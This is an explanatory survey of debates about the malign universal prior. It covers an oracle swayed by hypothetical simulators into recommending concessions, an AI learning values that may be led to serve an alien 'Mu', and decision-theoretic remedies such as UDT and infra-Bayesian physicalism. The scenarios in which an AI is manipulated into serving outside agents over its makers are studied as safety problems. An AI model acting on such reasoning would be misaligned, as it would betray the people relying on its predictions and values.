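Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance because he feared that after living safely for a million years he would no longer see why he should give away ten planets. One commenter replied that nothing he did now could bind his later self, any more than a child's promise to spend all his money on comic books binds the adult. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might still honour a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on them. The commenter answered that this fraction seems small to us because extra money soon loses its value, whereas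 a future utilitarian could put every extra planet to good use. Another commenter suggested that the AI might put the chance of receiving the reward at one half, so that an offer of ten planets would be worth five to it, still more than what it gave up.

Soares does not think that agents need to bind themselves. In his example, a driver will rescue a hitchhiker stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay on reaching town. Soares would pay at the cash machine because, when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. Another participant rejected this reasoning because he cares only about the real world, and by the time he reaches the cash machine he knows that he is alive in it. Calculating r and c does not settle this disagreement, since both agree that, before the rescue, it is better to be someone who would pay.

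In the end, Matolcsi promised only to support the plan and contribute to it if no serious new objection appeared. Soares still expected any rescue to come mainly from outside this plan. A powerful civilisation that met an unaligned AI could openly buy saved copies of the people the AI had replaced, without simulating anything. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to save copies. But Soares warned that the buyers might want human minds for their own purposes, and that the result was more likely to be strange than pleasant.

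## An oracle whose predictions simulators try to influence

Simulators who want an unaligned AI to spare its makers have to give it planets in return. An AI that only makes predictions has no use for planets, but simulators might influence it with far fewer resources by controlling what it observes. David Matolcsi describes how this could happen in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024). In his example, humanity has built a superintelligent *oracle*, an AI that honestly predicts what people will observe after each decision they might make. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and the humans must go to war or give in. They ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of each decision ten years later.

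Setting simulations aside, the humans would win the war and the concessions would be harmful and unjust, so the president is more likely to approve of war. But the oracle also considers whether it is simulated. A short simulation that contains only an oracle and its observations takes little computation, so for each real oracle facing such a decision, there could be millions of simulated ones. The oracle concludes that it is probably simulated, and that one natural reason to simulate it is to influence real oracles that reason this way. Human values seem unusual to the oracle, and less common than the aliens' values, so it expects most simulators to side with the aliens. They would show it a displeased president if it recommended war and a pleased one if it recommended concessions. The oracle therefore predicts approval after concessions, and the humans give up the territory.

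One commenter called this an elementary error. Matolcsi replied that the oracle is right to think it is probably simulated, because most instances like it are. The oracle is also just reporting what it expects to observe, not seeking a reward. If the simulators do what it expects, its prediction comes true for nearly every instance that makes it. The prediction fails in the base environment, where the oracle's makers live. Another commenter thought the oracle was defective because its makers wanted to know about their own world.

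The people affected may also have good reason to disagree with the oracle about the probabilities. In Matolcsi's story, a poor farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him. Designers could build the oracle to assume that all the humans exist whenever it does. It could then no longer believe it was in a simulation containing only itself, but Matolcsi thinks simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with what is at stake, the future of a universe.

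### Predictions and stakes

Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was asking for a probability at all. Suppose the oracle is 99.9 per cent confident that it is simulated. In the base environment, the president approves of war with probability 0.9 and of concessions with probability 0.2. In the simulations, the president always approves of concessions and never of war. A decision the president approves of is worth 1,000,000 units in the base environment, where large parts of a universe depend on it, and 1 unit in a simulation.

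| | War | Concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval in the base environment | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of approval in a simulation | 0 | 1 |
| The oracle's prediction | 0.0009 | 0.9992 |
| Expected value, with stakes included | 900 | about 201 |

The oracle's prediction makes concessions look more than a thousand times as likely to succeed as war, but war is worth more than four times as much. Comparing policies gives the same ranking, since with one base instance and 999 simulations, a policy of recommending war is worth 900,000 and one of recommending concessions is worth 200,999. To reverse the ranking, the simulators would need more than 700,000 simulations, each worth a full unit. Matolcsi doubts that simulations could ever matter that much in total, because they run on a small part of some base environment's resources.

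The oracle's answer doesn't take these stakes into account. Even if the oracle knew that the base environment matters a million times more, it would still have to answer 0.9992, because that is the correct answer to the question. One remedy is to weight each instance by its importance before calculating the probabilities. With the figures above, the weighted chances of approval are about 0.90 for war and 0.20 for concessions, almost the same as in the base environment. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers such weighting but is pessimistic about it, because someone would have to define importance correctly before the system could learn anything about the world. Telling the oracle to consider only the base environment raises a similar problem, because its makers would have to define "base environment" for a system that reasons about every possible universe.

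Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He suspects that simulators are especially interested in how young civilisations think about simulations, so while writing about the subject he considers it likely that he is in a short simulation that will soon end. He thinks there is a decent chance he will see a message in the sky thanking him for his work. But if a friend offered him a $100 bet on it, he would refuse, because the money would be worthless if the message appeared. He recommends that nobody act differently because of such arguments.

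### How much the oracle must know about the simulators

The oracle's answer depends on what the simulators want, and several commenters doubted that the oracle could find this out. Some simulators might favour the humans, and an argument for obeying one kind of simulator seems to work equally well for obeying its opponents. The same problem arises when religious believers threaten each other with different hells.

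However, a prediction can change even if the two sides are almost evenly matched. Suppose a fraction f of the simulators favour the aliens and the rest favour the humans, each side showing the oracle whatever supports its cause. The chance of approval after concessions is then higher than after war whenever

0.999 × (2f − 1) > 0.001 × 0.7,

which means that f only has to exceed about 0.50035. The base environment gets so little weight in the prediction that the slightest imbalance among simulators outweighs everything the oracle knows about the war.

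One of Matolcsi's critics believes that even this much is impossible, because simulators with almost any values might run the simulation. Matolcsi replies that some actions would suit all these simulators. For example, the humans could hand over power to an AI that works out what possible simulators want and gives it to them. He also expects a superintelligence, perhaps running simulations of its own, to learn at least something about which values are common. He acknowledges that this is speculative, but the calculation shows why the oracle would not need to learn much.

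### The malign universal prior

Matolcsi presents his story as a simpler form of an argument Paul Christiano made in 2016 about the universal prior. Counting simulations fails in an infinite universe. If the oracle instead weights its possible locations by the universal prior, simulators don't have to run many simulations and may need only one, in a place with a very short description, in a universe with very simple laws. Christiano called the universal prior *malign* because he thought agents with their own goals could control some of its most important predictions.

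Some of the short programs in the universal prior compute whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those. These beings could discover that their universe has simple laws and infer that they contribute to the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. They could then look for someone elsewhere who is about to use the prior to make an important decision, reproduce the data that person has already seen, and add a false continuation. A program that computes their universe and reads out this record would fit the data perfectly until the decision.

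Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses a made-up programming language to explain how such an indirect program could be the shortest. The language deletes any letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. It also has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code. The shortest program for almost any task uses this command, and so loses any safety features that the new language has and ordinary code lacks. Similarly, the shortest program for predicting what a person will type next might be one that computes a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating that person.

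Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, to estimate how short such a program could be. He thinks the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a method of reading out data might together take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He estimates that the data of someone making an important decision with the universal prior would contain at least a million bytes, so any program that fits the data must be far longer than the simulators' laws. This comparison doesn't show how many more bytes are needed to get from those laws to this particular decision.

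The simulators can save some of those bytes by targeting only certain universes and decisions. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the simulators' own universe, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. On these guesses, simulators who ignore everything else can give each remaining target between a billion and a trillion times as much weight. This saves about 30 to 40 bits, which a program that simply records a camera in the real world would need to describe the camera.

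Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for years and then lie without containing an instruction to lie, which could make it longer than a program that is always honest. The program contains the laws of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe decide for themselves when to start lying.

The simulators also have to guess where a program would read out its data. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retells his argument as a story about a civilisation that discovers its physics is equivalent to a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with only 22 states. The civilisation suspects that it exists because someone is using the universal prior, and spends a little of its wealth on sending messages out. Even if it has only a 1 per cent chance of trying this, that adds at most about 7 bits to the description of what it does.

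A critic in the same discussion objected that the civilisation cannot learn from the inside how its machine produces output. If the output depends on 80 independent instructions with three options each, identifying the right one of 3^80 possibilities takes about 127 bits. However intelligent the inhabitants are, their guesses can be no better than the probabilities they start with. Christiano answered that a program that reads a camera must also specify an output method, and that a camera is awkward to pick out using the laws of physics. The civilisation could try many output methods at once and use whatever is easiest to read, such as the most energetic events in its universe or patterns of matter the size of stars. This makes his comparison plausible, but neither side has written the programs whose lengths they are comparing.

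### A real planet and its simulated copy

Wei Dai made the comparison more precise in a comment that Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Suppose the real planet and its simulators are in separate universes with the same laws, P, but different starting conditions, S for the planet's universe and S′ for the simulators'. The simulators build full-scale physical copies of the planet, with hidden machines that can intervene at crucial moments. A program that points to the real planet has a length of about

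K(P) + K(S | P) + K(pointer to the planet),

and one that points to a copy has a length of about

K(P) + K(S′ | P) + K(pointer to the copy).

Here K(S | P) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given P. The laws appear in both sums and cancel. The two programs therefore have similar weights if the starting conditions and the pointer have about the same total length in both. The simulators' technology and motives add nothing to the second sum, because they develop from S′ under the laws.

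If the program for a copy is d bits longer than the program for the planet, the copy has 2^(−d) times the planet's weight. A trillion such copies outweigh the planet if d is less than about 40. Dai assumes d is close to zero, in which case the people on the planet should constantly expect the laws of physics to fail. But if the copies share an address, like the 1,024 simulations in one building, together they weigh no more than a single copy there. Wyeth similarly denies in the comments that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one.

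The argument also requires that civilisations often become simulators. If only one in a thousand does, the simulations' combined weight falls by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. Dai thinks the number of simulations would more than make up for this, but whether it does again depends on their addresses.

Dai points out that years without an intervention may not make the people on the planet more confident that they are real. Simulators can stop a copy soon after intervening in it, then use the same resources to make a new copy of the planet's history up to a later date, so there would always be many copies in which nothing strange has happened yet. Wyeth replies that the program must also specify when the simulators intervene. Fewer than 2^20 moments, or about a million, can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so moments that are easy to describe must become rare in a long history.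 The people on the planet should therefore eventually learn that they are not in this kind of simulation. But the length of the description grows so slowly as history gets longer that fear of simulators could influence people for many years, especially around important decisions.

### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought the universal prior was a good way to reason. On that view, if the prior assigns a high probability to being simulated by someone who plans to intervene, we should take that possibility seriously too, and nobody is being attacked. He changed his mind after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal agents.

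He was persuaded because the universal prior does not take into account that a computer is making the predictions. It includes all programs that produce the data, whether the data come from a robot's camera, a cloud of dust or the inside of a star. We know that anything making inferences about our universe must be a physical part of it, so we would not take the dust cloud seriously. A program that points to the real predictor needs extra bits to rule out such places. The simulators care only about decision makers, so a program that reads the simulators' records does not need most of those bits.

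Vanessa Kosoy illustrates the problem in a comment on Xu's post. Wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world, and it wakes without memories. It soon understands the laws of the world, but they do not explain why it is the summoned being and not, say, a milkmaid. A simulation would explain this, because simulators would choose the point of view of whoever has the most power. The being therefore sets out to serve the simulators. Kosoy thinks that any powerful AI could make this mistake if it prefers simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations directly, and can work out what civilisations in other universes are like. Using a speed prior or a neural network would not avoid the problem.

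Wyeth's explanation also limits how many bits the simulators can save. If intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, a program can compute that universe, extract a description of intelligence from it, and use the description to find the predictor on the real planet. Pointing to the real predictor therefore cannot take many more bits than describing the simulators' physics. He thinks the argument is not obviously flawed, but lists several conditions that it has to meet:

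- The simulators' universe has simple laws, and intelligent life evolves there without the program having to specify it directly.
- Life evolves fairly early, because a late moment may need a long pointer.
- The inhabitants have a lot of computing power and care strongly about influencing other universes.
- They can coordinate with rival simulators, or the rivals happen to push in the same direction.
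- The real planet's universe is computable and preferably simple, and the people there can reason about the simulators.

Wyeth also suggests that it might be a philosophical mistake for life to take an interest in other universes. Even if all the conditions hold, he sees no overwhelming advantage for the simulators, and he guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. He concedes less than the title of his post suggests, since he accepts that the prior has a defect simulators might exploit, but not that they would succeed.

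### Doubts about the simulators' power

Charlie Steiner has argued that the universal prior is malign but that this is not a big deal. A commenter on Matolcsi's post cites him for the point that the simulators' advantage shrinks as people use the prior more often. If a universe contains many predictors, locating one of them takes few extra bits once the universe is described, so the simulators can save few bits. A reviewer of Xu's post argues that only a limited number of short programs contain simulators, and that far more people may use the prior than the simulators can influence. The reviewer regrets that Xu's detailed answers to objections do not include even a rough estimate of these two numbers.

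Other critics doubt that simulators could know enough to carry out the plan. The universal prior is uncomputable, so the simulators cannot exactly simulate someone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but that substitute has to produce answers in a reasonable time. It would therefore give little weight to the simulators' program, which computes whole galaxies for billions of years before it outputs anything useful. The simulators would influence only the universal prior, which nobody uses.

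The simulators might also have to simulate themselves. A predictor that considers all short programs will consider the one that computes their universe, so to simulate the predictor, they must also simulate their own universe. This simulated universe will always lag behind the original. By the time the simulators see which of their messages the predictor reads, it will be too late to write that message.

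Defenders reply that the simulators can reason about predictors without running them. A chess program can choose good moves even if it treats play beyond a certain depth as random, and one of ten experts advising a government can try to win its trust without building a copy of the government. Matolcsi also thinks computability is irrelevant. The simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, and the oracle would only have to make reasonable guesses about what exists elsewhere. His plain version then works, but it again relies on the number of simulations.

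Whether the critics are right about practical substitutes depends on how good the simulators' approximate reasoning is. Small errors might stay small, or they might grow each time a simulator reasons about a predictor that is reasoning about simulators. Computable substitutes are also not guaranteed to converge with more data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises this difficulty for the usual defences of the universal prior.

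Even with a lot of data, a dishonest program could cause a few harmful errors. In a computable world that does not depend on its predictions, the universal prior eventually predicts as well as the best program, so a dishonest program should lose its influence. But this guarantee limits only the predictor's total loss. Suppose that loss, measured in bits, can exceed an honest program's by at most 1,000. Assigning a probability of 0.001 to something that then happens adds about 10 bits, so the predictor could make up to about 100 such errors in a billion predictions and stay within the bound. One such error would be enough for the simulators if it came when the humans asked about war. A reviewer of Xu's post adds that the guarantee fails when the world depends on what the predictor says, as it does when humans follow an oracle's advice.

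As a defence, Xu suggests that people could choose the universal machine by a rule that depends on precise details of their history. The simulators would then have to compute that history to know which version of the prior to target, and the influence might not be worth the effort. Xu warns that simulators with enough computing power could compute the history anyway, or could coordinate with others who favour different machines.

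Matolcsi and Xu both say the argument may have little relevance to real systems. Matolcsi does not expect training to produce an oracle that honestly reports such predictions. Xu notes, however, that Christiano has made roughly the same argument about neural networks' bias toward some hypotheses over others.

### Can a better decision theory help?

When the calculation included stakes, the base environment determined the agent's choice even at a credence of 0.999 in being simulated. But a commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that calculating expected values also requires a prior over worlds. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, two other participants disagreed about whether a better decision theory could still help, given this dependence on a prior. One said that the malign prior looked more like a problem of decision theory than of belief. The other answered that an agent needs a model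 of its situation to choose actions, and that this model comes from the same prior. The agent holds a hypothesis planted by simulators as an ordinary belief about the world.

The effect of changing the decision theory depends on where the simulators get their advantage. Suppose there is one real oracle and one simulated one, with the same stakes as before, so that recommending war gains 700,000 units in the base environment and loses 1 unit in the simulation. Credences of 999 to 1 correspond to an advantage of about 10 bits, which could come from a shorter pointer to the simulated oracle, as in Wyeth's argument, or from a simpler universe. An agent that bases its credences on description length counts both kinds of bits. An agent using UDT counts the simplicity of each world but ignores pointers, unless its utility function depends on them.

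| Simulators' advantage | Credences from description length, with stakes | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits, from a shorter pointer | war | war |
| 20 bits, from a shorter pointer | concessions | war |
| 20 bits, from a simpler universe | concessions | concessions |

Twenty bits multiply the simulated unit by about 1,050,000, more than the 700,000 units at stake in the base environment. Including the stakes is therefore not enough if the agent's credences depend on pointers. A comment on Xu's post makes a similar case for UDT: malign hypotheses may dominate an agent's predictions of its own experience, but not its beliefs about the things it values. In Kosoy's own proposal, hypotheses describe the physical world without a separate rule for finding the agent in it. She says malign hypotheses would remain but would lose their enormous advantage in simplicity.

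UDT does not help in the last row, because P(w) itself favours the simulators' universe. One of Wyeth's commenters calls this danger a swindle. An agent whose prior gives too much weight to another universe would trade away its own universe for a small share of that one. A UDT agent would overvalue the offer, while a CDT agent would overestimate the probability that it is where the offer applies.

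The participant who blamed decision theory also proposed that the agent refuse to be influenced by simulators. He called simulators malign towards an agent if, given what it has observed, it is more likely to be in their simulation than in the real world. Simulators copy an agent's observations only if they expect it to do what they want. If its policy is to ignore them, they have no reason to run the simulation. He argued that the probability of being in the simulation then falls to zero, so they are not malign towards it.

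Refusing to comply works against simulators who can predict the agent's policy and care about the resources they use. If a simulation takes 1 unit of resources and successful influence is worth 1,000, they will run it whenever they see more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent will comply. The agent therefore has to refuse very reliably, and the simulators have to believe that it will before they begin. Xu describes a similar possibility for whole civilisations. If everyone concludes that the universal prior is malign and stops using it, nobody gains by trying to influence it, but a single civilisation that hasn't heard the argument could make the attempt worthwhile again.

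His opponent asked what it means for an agent to ignore its own model of the world. In a practical system, the model might be a black box that suddenly predicts a disaster of −10^10 units after most actions, with no sign that simulators are involved. The agent could not then tell a threat it should refuse from a real danger it should avoid. An agent can reason about who is threatening it only if it can see why its model makes a prediction.

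Experience might correct the agent's beliefs if the simulators' promises are false. In another exchange under Wyeth's post, a commenter imagined a CDT agent that obeys because it deduces that 99.9 per cent of its copies are in simulations where obedience brings an immense reward. Wyeth replied that the agent would learn from the first broken promise, although threats could stay credible for longer, as they do under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. The commenter answered that the simulators could ask for something irreversible, such as handing over all power, before any reward was due. The oracle's advice has the same problem, because the humans give up the territory ten years before the oracle learns whether the president approves.

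## An agent that must learn its values while it may be simulated

Including the stakes helped in the oracle's case because someone already knew that approval in the base environment mattered a million times more than approval in a simulation. An AI that is still learning what to value has no such figures. It might, for example, use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer the goals that best explain someone's behaviour, and then adopt those goals.

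In a 2016 forum discussion of Christiano's argument about the universal prior, one participant described how a simulator could exploit this. The simulator, an alien superintelligence called Mu, shows the AI "mumans", who look and act like humans but want what Mu wants. If the AI thinks it is probably in Mu's simulation, it will conclude that the people it is watching are probably mumans, and that it should serve Mu.

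The participant accepted that an AI that knows its utility function can still act for the base environment, either by using UDT or just by taking the stakes into account. But an AI that learns its values must first find its utility function, and Mu can interfere with that search.

### Two sets of values and two locations

Suppose there is one AI in the base environment and 999 copies in Mu's simulations, all with the same observations. The AI in the base environment watches humans, and the copies watch mumans. Each AI can serve human values or Mu's values. The AI in the base environment produces 1,000,000 units of whichever value it serves, and each copy produces 1 unit. The table shows the total value of each policy.

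| What the AI values | Serve human values | Serve Mu's values |
|---|---|---|
| Human values, in every location | 1,000,999 | 0 |
| Mu's values, in every location | 0 | 1,000,999 |
| In each location, whatever the beings there value | 1,000,000 | 999 |

An AI that already has human values or Mu's values serves those values. Its calculation is well defined, and it doesn't need to know where it is.

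Now suppose the AI has to adopt the values of the beings it is watching and pursue them everywhere. If it counts instances, it assigns a probability of 0.999 to these beings being mumans, and so to Mu's values being the ones to adopt. Serving Mu then has an expected value of 0.999 × 1,000,999, or about 1,000,000, compared with about 1,001 for serving humans. The AI in the base environment makes the same calculation and uses its universe to serve Mu. The higher stakes there no longer favour humans, because the base environment is worth as much under Mu's values as under human ones.

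The last row of the table is safer. The AI there wants human values to prevail where there are humans and Mu's values where there are mumans, so the base environment outweighs the simulations by about a thousand to one. But this comparison assumes that one unit of Mu's values counts as much as one unit of human values. The AI cannot learn the scale by watching people's choices, because someone who valued everything a thousand times as much would make exactly the same choices. If the AI counts a unit of Mu's values as more than about 1,001 units of human values, it should serve Mu.

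The prior matters too, as it did for the oracle. If Mu and its simulations are in a separate universe whose description is 10 bits shorter than that of the humans' universe, the 999 units in the simulations are multiplied by 2^10, or 1,024. They then count for 1,022,976, more than the 1,000,000 in the base environment.

None of this would matter if mumans behaved differently from humans. The AI could then adopt the policy "serve humans if they behave like humans, and Mu if they behave like mumans", which gets the full 1,000,999 units in the last row whatever the prior or the scale. Because Mu imitates human behavior, the AI can make the same observation in locations where different actions are best, so it has to weigh the locations against each other.

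The instruction "adopt the values of the beings in front of you" is also an *indexical* goal, one that refers to the agent's own place. Two copies of the AI with this instruction and the same observations can want opposite things. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists indexical goals among the open problems that work on UDT has uncovered. Such goals are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent that examined them would want to change them, and the post argues that UDT "solves" this only through an implicit assumption. In the example, someone has to replace the instruction with a single utility function over all the locations before UDT can compare policies. The table shows that the choice of utility function can determine who gets the base environment.

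In the 2016 discussion, the person who answered the objection agreed that UDT solves only some of the possible problems, because something like the universal prior has a role in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function. They and the critic disagreed about how far the problem extends. The critic thought it would arise in most realistic AI systems, since they must reason abstractly about environments too complex to simulate. The respondent expected the problem to block any formal analysis of an AI for now, but was less sure that it would last.

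### Can the AI ignore simulations?

Another reader of the discussion suggested that the AI behave as if it were outside any simulation. Mu could still deceive its own copies of the AI, but the AI in the base environment would learn the right values. This works well in the example. The AI treats the beings it is watching as humans and serves human values everywhere, and Mu loses only 999 units. The reader thought Mu could not influence an AI that refused to consider it.

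The reply was that it is unclear how to specify which hypotheses to ignore, and the reader accepted this. Programs in the universal prior are not labeled as simulations. A rule excluding every program that computes a universe and then reads out the contents of a computer inside it would exclude the true hypothesis for a real AI, which runs on a computer and receives its camera images as data on that computer. A rule excluding programs in which an intelligent being chose what the AI would observe would rule out Mu, but also the AI's own developers, who choose its training data and test it in artificial environments.

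Vanessa Kosoy, who told the story of the summoned being, has considered a similar remedy. She calls the study of what potential simulators might be like *metacosmology*. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she suggests that it might help engineers build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but warns that building one might be very difficult. This knowledge is also dangerous, because the more a superintelligent AI knows about potential simulators, the more they can influence it. She thinks anyone who studies metacosmology should commit in advance to refusing blackmail from simulators.

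Even with a perfect filter, an AI may find a model of people that predicts their behaviour as well as ours does but attributes undesirable values to them. The AI might not use concepts such as "human" or "killed", so its designers could not count on it to know that humans don't like to be killed. More observations of behaviour would not help if both models predicted them equally well. Mu's scheme is a special case in which someone deliberately makes the wrong model fit the data.

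### Starting from a view of the whole world

Kosoy's own approach, developed with Alexander Appel, is *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which she explains in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The usual mathematical models of an agent put a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, and each hypothesis has to predict what will cross that boundary. The laws of physics alone are not enough to predict this, because they describe particles and fields, not what a camera will record when it turns two degrees to the right. The agent must add a *bridge rule* that translates the physical world into its own observations. In a program that first generates a world and then finds the agent, the pointer and the code for decoding the agent's inputs make up the bridge rule.

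Kosoy argues that bridge rules make absurd hypotheses look simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera, and every pixel turns black. An ordinary agent can hypothesize that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. This adds little complexity, since "all pixels black" is a very short description of its observations. A physicist would dismiss the idea because nothing is special about this camera, and the laws of physics would need a long and contrived addition to single it out. Kosoy adds that an ordinary agent cannot make sense of theories about how it came to exist, such as evolution, because it defines everything in terms of its own experiences.

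In her approach, a hypothesis describes the whole world from outside, and the agent has to find itself in that world. The agent knows its own source code and searches the hypothetical world for places where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. If its code runs nowhere in a world, the agent can more or less ignore that world.

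The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with an agent's inability to contain a complete model of a world larger than itself, or of a predictor simulating it. Kosoy allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day, with a regular pattern on even days and something it doesn't understand on odd days. An ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly assumes the odd bits are fair coin tosses may fail to learn the regular pattern as well. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the odd bits unspecified and still learn that pattern.

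This caution alone does not defeat Mu. If the AI in the last row of the table puts "I am in the base environment" and "I am in a simulation" into one set without assigning them probabilities, each policy is worth nothing in its worst case, because serving humans achieves nothing in a simulation and serving Mu achieves nothing in the base environment.

The physicalist part helps more. Without bridge rules, Mu gains nothing from having a simulation that is easy to point to. In a later forum exchange, a defender of the approach asked what a hypothesis about simulators could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis could not. One possible answer, the defender said, was that the strength of the electromagnetic force could have a value that simulators like to use. The AI would then have real evidence that it is simulated, and it might be rational to take that evidence seriously.

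An advantage that came from a simpler universe would remain, as it did for the oracle that used UDT. This is expected, because the defender described the theory as a formal version of UDT with some extra conditions on what the utility function can depend on. The theory has only a rule for evaluating policies, with no separate expectations about what the agent will observe.

The other side thought that any method of evaluating policies by their consequences would do fairly well, but warned that the AI would be vulnerable again if it defined its utility by applying the universal prior to its experience of a human, with or without bridge rules. The defender hoped for a theorem showing that an AI and its user would come to hold the same beliefs if they lived in the same universe and both reasoned this way, but had neither proved it nor stated it exactly.

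Infra-Bayesian physicalism also makes demanding assumptions. The agent must know its own source code, and there must be a mathematical test for whether a physical world is running that code. Someone must still choose a prior over possible worlds. To learn human values, the AI would also have to find its users in the world it describes, and in Mu's simulation it would find mumans.

### Agents that predict themselves

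*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) modifies AIXI by making the agent part of the world it predicts, but keeps the universal prior. AIXI predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. The new agent also predicts its own actions, so its hypotheses are about whole universes that contain it.

As a result, what the agent learns about itself can be evidence about others. If two AI systems come from the same base model, one that notices it is inclined to cooperate has reason to expect that the other is too. The agent therefore reasons like a follower of EDT and can cooperate with its copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium for games between such agents. In one, every agent's policy is its best response given its beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it.

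The universal prior favours this kind of reasoning. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent's program. Describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two identical ones takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to copy the program. The prior therefore gives much more weight to universes with similar agents, so an agent with this prior expects to find others like itself before it has any evidence of them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

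They also prove that these agents will learn to predict the true universe if the prior gives it some weight. This condition, the *grain of truth*, is hard to meet when agents predict one another, because each must consider universes that contain agents as complex as itself. They solve this with *reflective oracles*, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. The agents can then have consistent beliefs about one another without reasoning endlessly about what each thinks the others think.

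For an AI that may be in Mu's simulation, this solves only part of the problem. The guarantee is about prediction, and an agent can predict the behaviour of mumans perfectly while mistaking them for humans. The theory is also about reinforcement learners, which receive rewards as part of their observations, so if Mu controls the observations, it can control the rewards too. An agent that includes itself in its model of the world can learn how its choices are connected with those of its copies, but it doesn't learn from this which values the copies ought to serve.

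### Committing to a prior too early

The self-predicting agent updates its beliefs as it learns, while a UDT agent keeps evaluating policies by its original prior. Wyeth, who also studies universal agents such as AIXI, criticises this continued use of the original prior in two posts.

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth asks when the prior should be fixed. A UDT agent keeps every commitment it would have wanted to make at some earlier time, but he found that supporters of UDT disagree about how early. The strongest version goes back to before the agent existed, in case someone reasoned about its program when deciding whether to build it. The agent would then act on beliefs formed without any knowledge of the universe. He thinks a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs, which an agent using UDT can never correct.

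Wyeth has a further objection to Wei Dai's version, in which the agent also keeps acting on its early beliefs about mathematics. An agent that once got a calculation wrong might follow a bad strategy forever, even after finding the error. Wyeth writes that he would not build a robot that way.

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* describes the cost as a tax the agent pays to universes that do not exist. In Wyeth's example, Omega tosses a coin and offers you $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, you get $1,000, but only if you would have refused the $10. Before the toss, refusing is the better policy because it is worth $500 on average, compared with $5 for accepting. But suppose engineers see the coin land tails and then build a UDT agent whose prior gives heads a probability of 1/2. The agent refuses the offer, and its makers forgo $10 for the sake of an outcome they knew had not happened.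 Wyeth also considers what happens if Omega keeps demanding another $10 because of the same toss. If the $1,000 depends on agreeing to every demand, a policy of paying looks worthwhile for up to 99 demands.

With a universal prior, the agent might owe this tax to every computable universe. Wyeth therefore calls UDT malign in much the same sense as the universal prior. Even if a UDT agent had a lucky prior and became powerful, Wyeth would count it as an alignment failure unless its prior was very close to its makers' beliefs. He wants agents to update at least until they know what we know.

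Supporters of UDT reply that agents built on other theories will want to become updateless anyway. An agent that can rewrite itself benefits from committing to good policies about future coin tosses, so it seems wasteful to build it with a theory it will immediately abandon. UDT has the advantage of *tiling*, meaning that an agent using it would want its later versions to use it too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the conditions under which several versions of UDT tile.

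Wyeth accepts that a powerful agent would want to make commitments about its future behavior, but he sees no strong reason for it to undo what it has already learned. In the first post, he proposes instead an agent that uses EDT and everything it currently knows to choose its future policy. He admits that this is not a tidy theory. If the agent can rewrite itself as soon as it is switched on, it may commit to a policy while it knows almost nothing, and so have the same problem as UDT. In the second post, he suggests that designers could prevent the agent from changing its code until it is roughly as intelligent as they are, or give it a prior that makes it cautious about changing itself. He recommends that people who want to adopt UDT start from a recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know now.

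One commenter on the first post thought Wyeth was too quick to dismiss other universes. The commenter argued that if we can't rule out that all mathematically possible universes exist, or that we ought to care about them, our decisions need to take them into account. Wyeth said he gave roughly a 33 per cent chance that our universe belongs to such a collection, but he suspected that a superintelligence would consider it a philosophical mistake to take the idea seriously. He also argued that the simplicity of a collection is no reason to believe in it, because specifying which universe is ours adds back the length we save by describing them all at once.

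A compromise would let the prior change slowly. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a rule called "Eventual Learning", under which the agent always uses UDT with the beliefs it had at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. For example, the agent might use its beliefs from day 10 when it reaches day 100, and its beliefs from day 100 when it reaches day 10,000. If it saw Omega's coin land tails on day 10, it would keep refusing the $10 until day 100, then accept it from then on. The delay lets the agent keep some bargains about recent events without losing out forever because of something strange in its original prior.

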